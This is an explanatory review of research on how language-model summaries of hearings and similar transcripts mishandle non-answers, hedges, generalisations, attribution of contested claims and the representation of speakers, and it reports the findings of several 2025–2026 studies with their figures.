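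Both errors make a politician seem more forthcoming than the annotators judged. A model that made them while summarising could easily write that a witness had "indicated" or "confirmed" something the reply never addressed. The clarity score does not detect the first error, because dodges and implicit replies both count as ambivalent. The same Grok system scored 0.80 on clarity and 0.51 on the nine labels.

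Other models can judge replies to be less clear than they are. *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering* (Prahallad, Choudarypally and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on about 2,000 of the presidential pairs. With the best prompt, which included examples and a step-by-step procedure, the model labelled 64% of replies correctly for clarity. It recognised only 42% of the clear replies, and the annotators had labelled about half of its "clear non-replies" differently. This was a small study with simple prompts, and the other teams' results show that the same model can do much better. Still, it suggests that a model's errors won't necessarily favour the witness, and that changing the model or prompt could reverse their direction.

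Turk and colleagues found that the large models scored an average of 4.7 points higher out of 100 when they saw everything the interviewer had said instead of only the question to be judged. Gemini and Qwen also did better when the prompt named the president, but GPT-5 did not. A name might help a model work out what a reply refers to. It might also lead the model to rely on a politician's reputation, since the four presidents gave clear replies at different rates, from 22% for Obama to 37% for Biden. In a hearing, a summariser that relied on a witness's reputation for evasion would not apply the same test to everyone.

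### From interviews to hearings

The competition included no hearings, and Thomas and colleagues warn that systems built for presidential interviews may not work in settings such as parliamentary debates. The closest evidence on hearings comes from Ferracane and colleagues, whose crowdworkers disagreed about more than half of the witnesses' replies. They disagreed partly because they also had to judge sincerity, while Thomas and colleagues deliberately left intent out and trained their annotators for a week. But leaving out intent can't remove all of the disagreement, because some of it was about whether the witness had answered at all.

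The nine labels also assume that the question asks for something, but many of the hearing questions in Rudra and colleagues' C-QUERI dataset are accusations. If a member accuses an agency of failing to act and the witness lists what it did, the reply is arguably an implicit no, a deflection, or a direct rebuttal. To label it, an annotator has to decide whether the member wanted information.

A graded measure might avoid some of these forced choices. Alvarez and Morrier's *Measuring the quality of answers in political QAs with large language models* (2026), which Thomas and colleagues cite as related work, concerns the quality of answers rather than types of evasion. A quality score could place a partial answer between a full answer and none, but a committee aide would still need to know which part was missing.

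Transcripts also omit tone of voice, hesitation and gestures, which viewers use to judge whether someone is avoiding a question. Partly for such reasons, Thomas and colleagues advise against treating a model's labels as evidence about a politician unless a person has checked them in context.

### From labelling to summarising

Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that a model mentions non-answers in its summaries. The test prompts state that evasion is possible, list its forms and require a verdict on every reply. In their step-by-step prompt, Prahallad and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to identify what the question asked for and then decide whether the reply supplied it. A request to summarise a hearing in 200 words contains none of these instructions, and the model has to choose a few points from dozens of exchanges. It might correctly label the witness's "deep commitment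 to safety" a dodge if asked, but still write in a summary that the witness "stressed the company's commitment to safety".

A full transcript makes the task easier in one respect, because it includes the questioner's reaction to the reply. In the constructed exchange, the member's remark "I asked whether you tested it before release" is strong evidence that the first reply fell short. A model that sees only the first question and reply doesn't have that evidence.

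## Experiments on whether hedges survive rewriting

A language model that rewords testimony can make the witness sound more or less sure than they were. Researchers have measured how often rewriting changes a text's certainty by giving models short texts to rewrite and comparing each result with the original. Most models made claims more certain more often than less certain, although many of the changes were slight and a few models did the opposite. Most of the texts were scientific findings or radiology reports. None came from a hearing, and the closest to spoken testimony was a set of Japanese medical videos.

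### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested what they call certainty distortion, which is a change in how confident a claim sounds after a model has rewritten it. They start from an imaginary function c, which gives the certainty of any text as a number from 0 to 1. The certainty difference between a source and a model's output is then

δ = c(output) − c(source)

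A positive δ means the output sounds more certain than the source, and a negative δ means it sounds less certain. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero.

The researchers could not measure c directly from a sentence, because "I believe" has no agreed value between 0 and 1. They instead estimated δ by having an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the two texts. The judge saw them as Text A and Text B, without being told which was the original, and chose one of five verdicts from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". Such judges can favour a text because of its position, so the researchers ran every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. If the judge chose the same text both times but with different strength, they used the weaker verdict. If it chose opposite texts, they counted the pair as a tie.

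Take the witness's reply in the constructed exchange, "I believe some evaluations were run." The table shows five possible rewrites, with invented verdicts:

| Rewrite | Verdict with the original first | Verdict with the rewrite first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The witness confirmed that evaluations took place. | Clearly more certain | Clearly more certain | +2 |
| The company ran some evaluations. | Clearly more certain | Slightly more certain | +1 |
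| The witness believed that some evaluations had taken place. | No clear difference | No clear difference | 0 |
| The witness remembered some evaluations. | Slightly more certain | Slightly less certain | 0 |
| The witness thought there might have been some evaluations. | Slightly less certain | Slightly less certain | −1 |

Three of the five rewrites changed the certainty, a distortion rate of 60%. Two raised it (40%) and one lowered it (20%). The rate doesn't measure the size of a change, so a shift to "confirmed" counts the same as a much milder one.

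The measure also covers only certainty. Adding an evaluator, as in "The company ran some evaluations," doesn't affect the score. And if a summary reported the company's "deep commitment to safety" as firmly as the witness expressed it, δ would be zero, even though the summary hid the fact that the witness hadn't answered the question.

### How far to trust the judge

To check the judge against people, Belem and colleagues recruited 138 American graduates and, after excluding nine who failed quality checks, had each compare 20 pairs from a pool of 240. The judge's verdicts correlated with the annotators' average at 0.47, while a typical annotator's correlated with the average of the others at 0.34. The judge is therefore at least as good a guide to the general view as one more person would be. However, the annotators often disagreed with one another, and their agreement score was only about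 0.25, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers also tested earlier versions of the judge on findings they had deliberately altered. The best version recognised 99 of 100 sentences that models had made less certain and 91 of 100 that models had made more certain. But it also found a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were supposed to be equally certain, including nine increases in certainty. Some of those pairs may really have differed, since even the researchers often disagreed about them. Still, part of any distortion rate is probably noise, so a rate of 15% would be much weaker evidence of distortion than a rate of 60%.

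The choice of threshold matters even more. When the researchers rewrote findings as news and counted only the "clearly" verdicts, the distortion rate was between 4.3% and 15.6%, depending on the model. Including slight changes raised it to between 44% and 75%. A slight change may not matter in a news story, but a committee may later argue over whether a witness said "we tested it" or "I believe we tested it."

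### What happened to findings and radiology reports

The main experiment used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, each one sentence long. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they expressed uncertainty. The models paraphrased the findings or rewrote them as a New York Times journalist might, and they paraphrased the X-ray sentences or simplified them for patients. These are the percentages of rewrites in which the certainty changed in either direction:

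| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | X-ray sentence, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

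News rewrites had the highest rates. One source sentence said that studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make certain amputation wounds regenerate. GPT-5.4-nano kept those words, while Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "Scientists have discovered". The request for a news style probably explains part of the difference in rates, and a request for a neutral briefing might cause fewer changes. But the models also changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of findings when asked only to paraphrase them.

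Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama were the exceptions. GPT-5.4-nano was roughly balanced on the findings but raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it on the X-ray sentences. Llama was balanced on the findings and lowered certainty more often than it raised it on the X-ray sentences.

These averages include many sentences that were already confident, so the least certain quarter of the scientific findings is more relevant to hearings. Every model except GPT-5.4-nano made between 50% and 75% of those findings more certain. The models did the same to 25% to 30% of the least certain X-ray sentences. One reason for the gap might be that a model has seen many confident statements about, say, antibiotics, but none about a particular patient's lungs. If so, testimony about what happened at one company in March might be more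 like the X-ray sentences, but nobody has tested this.

Some of the changes made a claim more certain without removing a word like "may" or "suggests". In one study, three in four participants "perceived the advertisements to breach" at least one rule for alcohol advertising. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that they "identified alcohol advertisements as violating" the rules. It still attributed the judgement to the participants, but "identified" implies that they were right. A summariser that replaced "the senator believed the agency had broken the law" with "the senator identified violations" would make the same mistake and take sides in a dispute.

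Larger models still often distorted certainty when rewriting news. The distortion rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% for a smaller Gemini model to 69.5% for a larger one. GPT-5.4's rate was 46.1%, slightly worse than that of its smallest version. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty in 31% of the rewrites and raised it in only 15%, so its summaries might be more likely to make a firm witness sound evasive than the reverse.

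### Shorter texts and longer ones

Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty, which gives some support to the idea that models cut hedges to save words. But among rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of the news versions. A generous word limit may therefore help, but it won't be enough if the model replaces "suggests" with "shows".

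The researchers also tested models on whole documents, which is closer to summarising a hearing. The models paraphrased 500 academic abstracts and summarised each in a sentence. They also paraphrased and simplified the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge matched the claims in each original with those in its rewrite, then compared the certainty of the two claims in each pair.

In the abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the matched claims, a lower rate than for single sentences, but increases outnumbered decreases by between 3 and 11 to one. In the X-ray reports, the rate was only 2% to 5%. The researchers did not check this version of the judge against independent human ratings, and they describe the results as initial evidence. Because the method compares only matched claims, it also misses any hedged claim that a summary leaves out altogether, such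 as the witness's "I believe some evaluations were run".

### Rewriting a rewrite

A staff member might turn an AI summary of a hearing into a briefing, and someone else might ask a chatbot to shorten the briefing for an email. Belem and colleagues imitated this repeated rewriting by having each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions.

Most of the damage to the scientific findings occurred in the first version, while damage to the X-ray sentences accumulated over repeated paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share made less certain stayed roughly flat for all the models. In one example, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Each change looks small, so a person who checked the last version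 only against the one before it might not object.

The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedging words per 100 words as the findings, so later versions had more hedges to lose. Careful testimony is often heavily hedged too. But a real chain usually involves different people and models, and any of them could go back to the transcript. It is safer to write each new version from the transcript, or at least check it against the transcript, than to rely on the previous summary.

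### When the hedge survives but the claim grows

A summary can keep every hedge and still overstate what a witness said. In the constructed exchange, a model could write, "The witness believed that the company evaluates its systems." This sentence keeps the hedge "believed" but turns a statement about some past evaluations into one about the company's general practice.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading scientific and medical journals. They looked for three ways of broadening a result: dropping the quantity or group it applied to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning the result into a recommendation. Two experts coded the texts, and a third researcher recoded 100 of them without knowing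 which came from models. The reported agreement was high, between 0.79 and 0.95, perhaps because a change of tense is easier to identify than a change of confidence.

One clinical trial found that patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement had more blood clots within 90 days than patients who took enoxaparin. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots. The model added a hedge ("suggests"), but it dropped the 90-day limit and turned a result about these patients into a general claim. A test that only counted lost hedges might have scored this as an improvement.

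Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. Given a simple request for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B produced 89 summaries that contained one, 69 more than the abstracts. Across the prompts tested, this excess ranged from 26 to 73 per 100 abstracts for the three worst models (Llama 3.3 70B, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek). The excess for Claude models was much smaller, between −1 and 20, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Newer models mostly did worse than older ones, although ChatGPT-4.5, the most recent OpenAI model in the study, had an excess of only 21.

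Claude did best here, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the highest distortion rates when Belem and colleagues asked for news. The studies used different versions, tasks and measures, so these results don't contradict each other. But a good result on one kind of distortion is weak evidence that a model will avoid another.

Readers may make the problem worse. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) found that laypeople considered broad, unquantified scientific claims more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. At a technical hearing, committee staff are usually closer to laypeople than to specialists, so they may take a broad sentence as a stronger claim than the witness would.

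### Are human writers any better?

People also drop hedges when they rewrite. Earlier research cited by Belem and colleagues suggests that human writers inflate about 30% of scientific findings in press releases, news and social media. If the alternative to a chatbot is a hurried person who also drops the "may", the chatbot's errors might not be a reason to avoid it.

One comparison suggests that the models were nevertheless worse than people at these tasks. Belem and colleagues applied their judge to news sentences that people had written about the same findings. It detected a change in certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. The comparison was not controlled, because the human writers had more context and did not receive the same instructions.

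Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of the same 100 medical articles by models and by experts writing for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds that a model's summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's, which is different from being 4.85 times as likely. For example, if 20% of the experts' summaries had contained one, about 55% of the models' summaries would have, a little under three times the experts' share. The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, not Claude.

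The right human benchmark for hearings would be committee staff who summarise testimony under a deadline, but these studies don't include them. Their human writers are journalists, who have reasons to make a finding sound exciting, and *Journal Watch* authors, who are specialists writing for other specialists.

### Does it help to ask for accuracy?

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts, one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrased findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The last instruction also removed most of the bias towards greater certainty, so increases and decreases became about equally common.

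About 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty of the source. These errors may cancel out on average, but if a model makes one official sound too sure and another too hesitant, both summaries are wrong.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a simple request. DeepSeek's excess rose from 26 to 67 per 100 abstracts and ChatGPT-4o's from 45 to 60, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. They speculate that the warning backfired, just as telling people not to think of something makes them think of it, but they did not test this. Asking for step-by-step work made no significant difference overall.

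These results can both be right. "Preserve the degree of certainty" specifies what to keep. A model told "do not introduce any inaccuracies" has to work out what would count as one, and it may not treat a broad present-tense sentence as inaccurate. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that the wording caused the different results. Even so, someone summarising a hearing would do better to ask the model to keep specific things, such as the witness's own hedges, quantities and dates, than to ask for accuracy in general. A stricter approach is to make the model record the certainty of each claim in a labelled field.

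*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models significantly altered the meaning of human-written essays even when asked to edit only the grammar. In a separate experiment with people, heavy use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer. Models can therefore weaken a position as well as strengthen one, which would matter for a witness who had given a clear yes or no.

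Changing a model's settings isn't an easy solution either. Models normally pick each word with some randomness, but with greedy decoding, or a "temperature" of 0, they always take the most likely word. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by adding certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. The most likely wording may be both more confident and closer to the scope of the source, but this is a guess, because the studies also used different models. Most chatbot users can't change the setting anyway.

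### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment on 2026 models, but two recent studies of research assistants suggest that related problems persist.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that drop qualifications, extend results beyond the conditions they were obtained in, and use conclusive phrases such as "definitively proves". The problem was worse when the user asked for an overview of a topic or asked which of two options was better. Someone who asks for a summary of a hearing is asking for an overview, and someone who asks who won an exchange is asking for a comparison.

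Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found what looks like the opposite error. He asked models whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions, taken from newly accepted papers and therefore presumably new. When GPT-6-Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it plainly said they were unstudied only 8% of the time. It usually acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having mostly answered it. Across 22 models, the more capable ones made better judgements but also had larger gaps between what they judged and what they wrote.

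This experiment bears directly on non-answers, although it did not test rewriting, because it shows that a model can recognise that a question is open and still write an answer that makes it seem half settled. When Zyskind replaced the most closely related paper with one that shared only the topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. A witness's reply that is on the right subject but lacks the requested fact might have the same effect as the closely related paper, leading a model to write that the witness "partly addressed" a question they had not answered.

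### From written hedges to spoken ones

Scientists choose their hedges and have time to revise them, whereas witnesses speak under pressure and mix their hedges with hesitation. The best available evidence on speech comes from *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, in which Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) studied 74 Japanese YouTube videos about medicine, each with a transcript of at least 10,000 characters. They had Qwen2 7B, a small model from 2024, summarise the transcripts, and then counted conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe", "kind of" and "I feel that", and formal ones, such as "it is considered that" and "not necessarily".

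Conversational hedges fell as a share of all words in the summaries. Formal hedges rose, but by less, so hedges became rarer overall. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, as did words about emotions and social life. The summaries became more like written explanations, with more institutional and technical vocabulary, rather than simply more assertive.

A summary should arguably drop conversational hedges. "Kind of" and "I wonder" are often filler that readers don't need, and Hansard's editors also tidy up speech. A fall in these hedges therefore doesn't by itself show that a summary is less faithful. The study can't fully settle whether faithfulness fell, because the researchers counted expressions from a list without examining what each one did in its sentence.

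The same words, however, can be filler in one answer and essential in another. If a witness says, "I think, you know, safety is kind of our top priority," a summary can safely drop "I think" and "kind of". If the witness says, "I think we finished the tests before the release," the committee needs the "I think" to know that the date still needs checking. A useful rule is to keep a hedge if the witness could later point to it if the claim proved false. Many hedges in hearings are of this kind, because witnesses know that members may quote their answers back to them.

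Wake and colleagues also found that the changes affected how a second model classified the videos, as either medically sound or containing harmful falsehoods. It missed only one of the 64 harmful videos when it read the full transcripts, but 32 when it read the summaries. It recognised four of the ten sound videos from the transcripts and eight from the summaries, so the summaries seem to have made all the videos look more trustworthy. Lost hedges can't be the whole reason, since the summaries also left out much else, but the result shows that a summary can hide signs that a speaker is unreliable.

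The researchers also tried having a model copy the health-related sentences word for word. This did not significantly change the rate of either kind of hedge. In a sample of eight videos, the model found only 23% of the relevant sentences, so copying doesn't solve the problem of omission.

### What is different about an adversarial transcript

The sentence tests give the model a hedge and a claim to rewrite in the same sentence, but in a hearing the two may be several minutes apart. A witness may say "we completed the review" and, three questions later, admit that they are relying on what a colleague told them. Whether a summary connects the two statements depends on how well the model links distant parts of a transcript, which tests with one-sentence sources can't measure.

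The meaning of a hedge also depends on the question. If a witness is asked about the March release and answers "I believe some evaluations were run," a rewrite could preserve the witness's degree of certainty and still mislead readers about that release.

An X-ray report expresses the certainty of one author. In a hearing, two people may express opposite views with equal confidence, as when the member is sure that the company refused the safety team's request and the witness is sure that it didn't. A single certainty score for the passage would have no clear meaning, and a summary needs to show who made each claim as well as keep the hedges.

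The direction of an error also matters to the people in a hearing. Raising the certainty of a scientific finding usually makes the researchers look better, but raising the certainty of testimony can either help a witness, by turning a guess into an assurance, or expose them to an accusation of having misled the committee. Lowering it can make a direct answer look evasive. Models that raise certainty more often than they lower it on scientific text will therefore not necessarily help the same side in every hearing.

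## Experiments on contested claims and on who is left out

Most of the experiments on hedges used text by a single author. A hearing has at least two sides, so its summary can also mislead by leaving out some speakers or by presenting one side's allegation as fact. Researchers have measured both faults in summaries of debates, meetings, conversations and news.

Nobody appears to have tested whether summaries of hearings, depositions or interviews record that a question went unanswered. A search of computer-science preprints found no such study, although it could have missed one in a law or political science journal.

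### The closest work on questioned witnesses

*Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues* (Bhardwaj, Arora and Akhtar, 2026) studied summaries of 376 testimonies in which an interrogator questions a witness about an event such as a robbery or murder. Annotators marked which exchanges described events, stated facts or described people, and labelled irrelevant or redundant ones "filler". They then wrote separate reference summaries of the events, the facts and the people.

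The researchers measured how closely models' summaries resembled these references. They also had GPT-4o mini play a police officer, an inspector and a senior inspector, and rate each summary from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coverage and clarity. The criteria included whether the summary captured lies and other deception, but not whether it recorded questions that the witness had failed to answer.

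The filler label would cause problems in a hearing. In one published example, the interrogator asks what a message said, and the witness replies "Already told that" and repeats the answer. The annotators reasonably labelled this filler because it adds nothing new. But in a hearing, as in the constructed exchange, a repeated question often shows that the first reply fell short, and a summariser that skipped the repetition would lose that evidence.

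Depositions, in which witnesses answer lawyers' questions under oath before a trial, are closer still to hearings. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, note that research on summarisation has largely overlooked them. Their prototype uses a model to list the key facts in a deposition and mark each as present, partly present or missing in a summary. It's a demonstration, and they report no accuracy results. A non-answer supplies no fact, so the list would include it only if the model recorded the lack of an answer as a fact, such as "the witness did not give a date".

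Much of the material for a direct test already exists. Rudra and colleagues have split congressional hearings into question-and-answer exchanges. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) provides labels for replies in real cross-examinations, including "no commitment made" for a reply that neither gives nor clearly implies an answer. QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts that researchers use to test summaries, includes an evidence session of a Welsh legislative committee, according to *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* (2025). It comes with a summary of the whole session and others on particular topics. But a model's summary is scored on how closely it resembles these reference summaries, so reporting a non-answer would raise its score only if the reference also reported it.

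### Reconstructing each speaker from the summary

The most thorough study of who gets left out is *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), which covers 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. The researchers chose debates this old because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts. Five models each summarised every debate by four methods, once from the original languages and once from the English translation, producing 2,000 summaries.

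Standard scores for summaries barely notice when two speakers' positions have changed places, so the researchers scored each speaker separately:

1. A model summarises the whole debate.
2. A different model, Qwen3, receives only the summary and the name of one speaker. It extracts the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that the summary attributes to that person.
3. A program compares this reconstruction with what the speaker really said. It uses BERTScore, which represents words as lists of numbers that reflect their meaning and matches each word in one text with the closest word in the other.
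4. The program repeats this for every speech, and the researchers compare the scores of different groups of speakers.

If a summary contains only the sentence "Several members criticised the cost", Qwen3 should find nothing under any individual's name, so each of those members scores zero. The method therefore penalises a summary that reports a criticism without naming who made it.

The score combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of the speech that has a match in the reconstruction, so it is low when the summary leaves out a speaker's points. Precision is the share of the reconstruction that has a match in the speech, so it is low when the summary credits speakers with things they did not say.

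The reconstruction step seems to work well. Three experts checked Qwen3's extractions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate. The researchers also repeated the step with three other models on a sample of speeches, and the scores from any two models correlated at 0.74 or more.

The comparison with the speech is weaker. The researchers tested it on an invented debate between three people about spending money on doughnuts. A faithful summary scored 0.77, and one that reversed two speakers' positions scored 0.50, but a legitimate paraphrase scored only 0.56. A low score can therefore mean that the summary used different words. This problem matters less for comparisons between early and late speakers in the same summaries, because the model paraphrases them all.

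### What happened to speakers in the middle

Most models scored worst on speakers in the middle of a debate. Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's scores by speaking order, and the table gives the fitted values for the first speaker, one halfway through and the last. The one-step summaries came from a plain request to summarise the debate, and the three-step summaries came from the staged method described below.

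| Model | First, one step | Middle, one step | Last, one step | First, three steps | Middle, three steps | Last, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

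The Claude models represented early speakers best, while the two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured the last speakers and left out many of those in the middle. Unlike the others, GPT-5 did not significantly underrepresent the middle speakers, though its scores declined slightly as a debate went on.

The researchers added the instruction "You must give equal attention to all speakers in your summary," but it had no significant effect on any model's order bias, and GPT-5's scores fell overall.

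Summarising in stages worked better. In the two-step version, the model summarises each speech on a form with headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal, then combines the forms into a summary of the debate. The three-step version adds a stage in between, where the model separately summarises all the issues, all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals.

Only the three-step version reduced order bias in every model. The two-step version did not significantly change the bias in the Claude models and made it worse in Phi-4 and Gemma 3. With Phi-4, the last speaker's implied score rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while the middle speaker's stayed at 0.08.

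Even with three steps, part of the improvement in fairness came from representing the first speakers worse. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for the first speaker fell by 0.09, while its score for the middle speaker rose by only 0.03. GPT-5 represented the middle speaker better in one step than any other model did in three, so someone who can choose the model may gain more by doing so than by adding steps.

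### Language, party and background

Most of the models also represented speakers of less widely used languages worse than English speakers. The researchers expected official English translations to remove this gap, but it remained. The translators may have lost some of the meaning, since the Parliament often translates through an intermediate language. The scoring could also be at fault, because it compares an English reconstruction with a speech in a language such as Estonian. The effect was smaller than the effect of speaking order, and in most hearings it would matter only for witnesses who testify in another language.

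A speaker's party matters more. The Claude models' summaries represented speakers from left-of-centre parties more fully than others. Phi-4 showed a similar bias, but only when it summarised in stages, because its one-step summaries omitted too many speakers for the researchers to detect a difference between parties. The gap was mainly in recall, so the summaries left out more of what speakers from other parties said but did not misreport it more often.

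This doesn't establish that the models favoured left-wing views. The researchers allowed for speaking order, but the regression they describe has no term for the length or topic of a speech, and some parties' speeches may have been easier to condense. Either way, a reader of the summary would learn less about what some parties said.

Summaries may also treat people differently according to their background. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) reports on how three smaller open models summarised life-story interviews. It concludes that the models were less suitable for comparing experiences across racial backgrounds and for analysing men's emotional experience. Many of the shifts were small, but they could matter when members of the public tell a committee how a policy has affected them, because the committee has usually invited them for the details of their experience.

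### From speeches to exchanges

In a congressional hearing the parties usually take turns, so a summary that neglects the middle would probably leave out about the same number of questions from each side. It would still be unfair to individual members. It could also leave out the best questioning, since a member who speaks halfway through can follow up on questions that earlier members failed to get answered.

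A bias in recall between parties would be more damaging. Members of one party often do most of the hostile questioning, especially when the witness comes from an administration the other party supports. If a summary left out more of that party's questions, it would also omit more of the witness's non-answers, and the witness would look more forthcoming.

For hearings, the staged method would need to change so that the model summarises each question together with its reply. Cunningham and colleagues have the model summarise each speech on its own, which makes sense in a debate, where most speeches can stand alone. In the constructed exchange, however, a model given only the witness's reply would file "deep commitment to safety" under "position", and the unanswered question about testing would be lost at the first step.

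The scoring would have to change too, because a sentence reporting that the witness didn't answer has little in common with anything the witness said. A better test would be to reconstruct the exchange from the summary, including what the member asked and whether the witness answered.

### Missing turns in conversations and local meetings

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) studied similar but much friendlier exchanges. Llama 3.3 70B summarised 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long. Annotators found that 29.7% of the summaries failed to mention at least one turn, usually one in the middle. The test was strict, because a summary had to acknowledge every turn except greetings, and many of the required turns were probably unimportant. But the conversations were also much shorter than a hearing, which can contain hundreds of turns.

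A test on local government meetings comes closer to a committee hearing. For *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), the reporter Hilke Schellmann and a team of academics and journalists gave four chatbots transcripts and minutes from meetings in Clayton County, Georgia; Cleveland; and Long Beach, New York. The chatbots were ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro. Each wrote short summaries of about 200 words and long ones of about 500, from three prompts for each length. The team ran every prompt five times and compared the results with summaries written by people.

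Every chatbot except Gemini wrote better short summaries than people did, with more facts and almost no fabrication. The simplest prompt ("Give me a short summary of this document") produced the most accurate short summaries. The chatbots' long summaries contained only about half the facts in the human versions and more fabrications than the short ones. People took three to four hours to write each long summary, while the chatbots took about a minute.

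The long human summaries contained more facts than the short ones, so the chatbots had more to match. The result therefore does not mean that a chatbot includes fewer facts when it has more space. The people also may not always have chosen the right facts. But a committee aide would want a summary of about 500 words from a three-hour hearing, and the team advised journalists to use summaries of that length only for background.

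It is also unclear how many of the missing facts concerned disagreements or unanswered questions. One prompt asked who spoke, what they spoke about, and which items the meeting approved or denied. That prompt suits a council, which votes on its agenda, but many hearings end without a vote, and their main results are the answers that members did and did not get.

### How allegations become facts

A summary that includes a contested claim also has to attribute it to whoever made it. The best evidence on this comes from research on news. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 summarise 2,000 articles about real events and retell the events as stories from the viewpoint of a character, such as a victim or a neighbour. Each model then checked the other two models' texts for six kinds of distortion.

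One of these, which the researchers call "claim laundering", occurs when the new text states as fact a claim that the article attributes to someone, as in "police said". The judges found it in 44.9% of the summaries and 34.0% of the stories.

The rate for summaries is very uncertain. It is an average over three judges, with a standard deviation of 24.5 percentage points, so some judges must have been far stricter than others. The judges also had to flag any claim that had lost its attribution, even if nobody disputed it. If police say that a road has reopened, for example, a summary can usually report this without attributing it to them. The share of summaries that turned a seriously contested claim into fact is therefore probably well below 44.9%.

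The lower rate for stories is also misleading, because the researchers excused changes that followed naturally from a narrator's viewpoint. They excused none in the summaries, which have no narrator. In a separate count that did not rely on a model's judgement, the summaries had 0.65 attributing phrases per 100 words and the stories had 0.28.

The summaries rarely made mistakes about who had done what. The judges found that only 1.4% of them left out the person responsible for a harmful act, and that none confused perpetrator and victim. The summary that presented the disputed memo as fact also correctly reported who was supposed to have refused whom, but it did not say that this was an allegation.

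Attribution is probably harder to preserve when summarizing a hearing than a news article. In an article, the reporter has already put "police said" next to the claim, and a model only has to copy it. In a transcript, the speaker's name may appear once above a long passage, and the speaker may be quoting someone else. If a member quotes a memo saying that a company refused, the model has to attribute the claim to the memo and the quotation to the member, and it can easily omit one of them.

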